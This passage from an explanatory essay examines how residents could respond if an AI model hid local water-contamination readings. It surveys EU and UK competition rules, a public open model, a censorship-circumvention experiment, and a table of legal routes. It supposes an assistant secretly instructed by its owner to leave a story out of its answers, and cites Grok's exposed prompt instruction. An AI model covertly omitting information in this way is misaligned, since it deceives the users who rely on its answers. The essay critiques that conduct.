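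A resident who distrusts an assistant can try another without asking permission, and regulators have been working to ensure that good alternatives exist. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must share search data with rivals under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, chatbots that search the web qualify for this data if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of service there or more than €50 million in investment. From January 2027, they can obtain records of what people searched for, which results Google showed and in what order, and what people clicked, but Google doesn't have to share its algorithms.

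The data should help rivals find good pages for common questions, but will probably help much less with questions about the wells. To protect privacy, Google must remove searches that contain rare terms such as full names and street addresses, and place every user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. A search for the plant's owner by name would probably be removed. Google had wanted to remove far more, and its original offer left out between 90% and 100% of unique searches.

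Click data also reflects what Google left out of its results. If Google never showed the inspectorate's page, nobody clicked on it, and a rival that learns from those clicks has no reason to rank it higher. The Commission forbids rivals to copy Google's results systematically, but they could still reproduce the same omission in systems they build themselves.

A companion decision opens features of Google's Android phones to rival assistants, and users should see the changes from July 2027, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Google must act on EU DMA guidance* (2026). The decision matters because many people use whatever assistant their phone offers first. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the final version for making five features depend on a certification scheme that Google runs.

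Britain's competition authority has concentrated on how Google treats the sites it draws on. In January 2026 it proposed rules that would require Google to rank results fairly, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to give businesses an effective way to raise problems. Under these rules, the local newspaper could complain that its story had vanished, even though nobody had written anything false about it. The authority also proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews. A newspaper that did so would protect its income, but readers of the overview would be less likely to learn about the wells.

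Governments can also pay for an alternative. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. The operator of a public assistant built on such a model would have no advertisers or plating plants to protect, but it would have to please the government, and Besley and Prat expected state-owned media to be easy for governments to capture. Where the state owns the water utility, residents would need the assistant to have independent management and secure funding, as some public broadcasters do.

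### Why people may not use an exit

Earlier European measures against Google suggest that many people will keep using the service they already use. PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* describes a University of Antwerp analysis which found that the measures had moved roughly six million people to the Firefox browser, while Google kept about 90% of the search market. Some of those who stayed may prefer Google.

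*The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) tested whether people would use a way around censorship if they were given one. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them, chosen at random, free access to a tool that bypasses China's internet censorship. Nearly half of the students who received only the tool never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

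Chen and Yang gave other students the same tool and also encouraged them for a limited period to read foreign news, partly through quizzes with small cash prizes. These students started reading it and continued after the encouragement ended. They learned more about events that the Chinese media had censored, trusted the government less and said they were more willing to act on their views. The students who ignored the free tool therefore seem to have underestimated how much they would value uncensored news.

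The students also passed a little of what they learned to their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that censorship could survive even if many more citizens had free access, because too few would use it to look for censored information, and those who did would pass on too little.

The students in the experiment attended leading universities in Beijing, and their situation differs from that of residents of a town with bad water. Reading foreign news in China may carry risks that switching assistants does not, and a resident with a rash has a stronger personal reason to look elsewhere. But the students almost certainly knew that their government blocks websites, whereas a plausible answer about old pipes gives the resident no hint that anything is missing. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a rival assistant alone won't correct an omission, and some evidence that a small push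 would help. A library or newspaper could provide that push by regularly publishing several assistants' answers to the same local questions.

### The routes applied to the wells

Suppose the town is in the EU. The inspectorate has posted its readings, and the local paper has reported them. The plating plant's owner also owns the main assistant and has secretly ordered staff to keep the story out of its answers.

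| Route | Who could use it | When | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation suit | Nobody, since the answer makes no false claim about anyone | Never | None |
| Injury claim | A resident who fell ill | After the illness, probably for years | Damages for her, and perhaps a change in design |
| GDPR request | A person the answers describe | About a month for a first reply | Correction of data about that person, but nothing about the wells |
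| Complaint to a regulator | Any user who suspects a breach | Months to years | Possibly the end of the order and a fine |
| Another assistant | Any resident | The same day | She may see the readings, but her neighbours won't unless she tells them |
| Publicity | Anyone with evidence of the order | Hours to weeks | The operator may back down, but doesn't have to |

Publicity has the best record of changing a system quickly, as with Grok's instruction about Elon Musk. But the users who exposed that instruction could read the prompt and spread the news on a network where others saw it. A company that hides its prompt and carries most of a town's news would face much less pressure to change.

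Every row except the injury claim also depends on somebody knowing or suspecting that the assistant is at fault, and none gives an ordinary reader a right to a reply about an omission. A modest new right could fill part of that gap by letting anyone name a public record, such as the inspector's readings, and ask the operator whether it has blocked the source or told the system to avoid the subject. The operator would have to answer truthfully and publish the answer with a date. It could still leave the record out, so the duty would interfere less with its speech than an order to include the readings, though an American operator would probably still challenge it. The owner of the plant would then have to admit ordering the omission or lie about it in public, and a regulator could act on the false statement.
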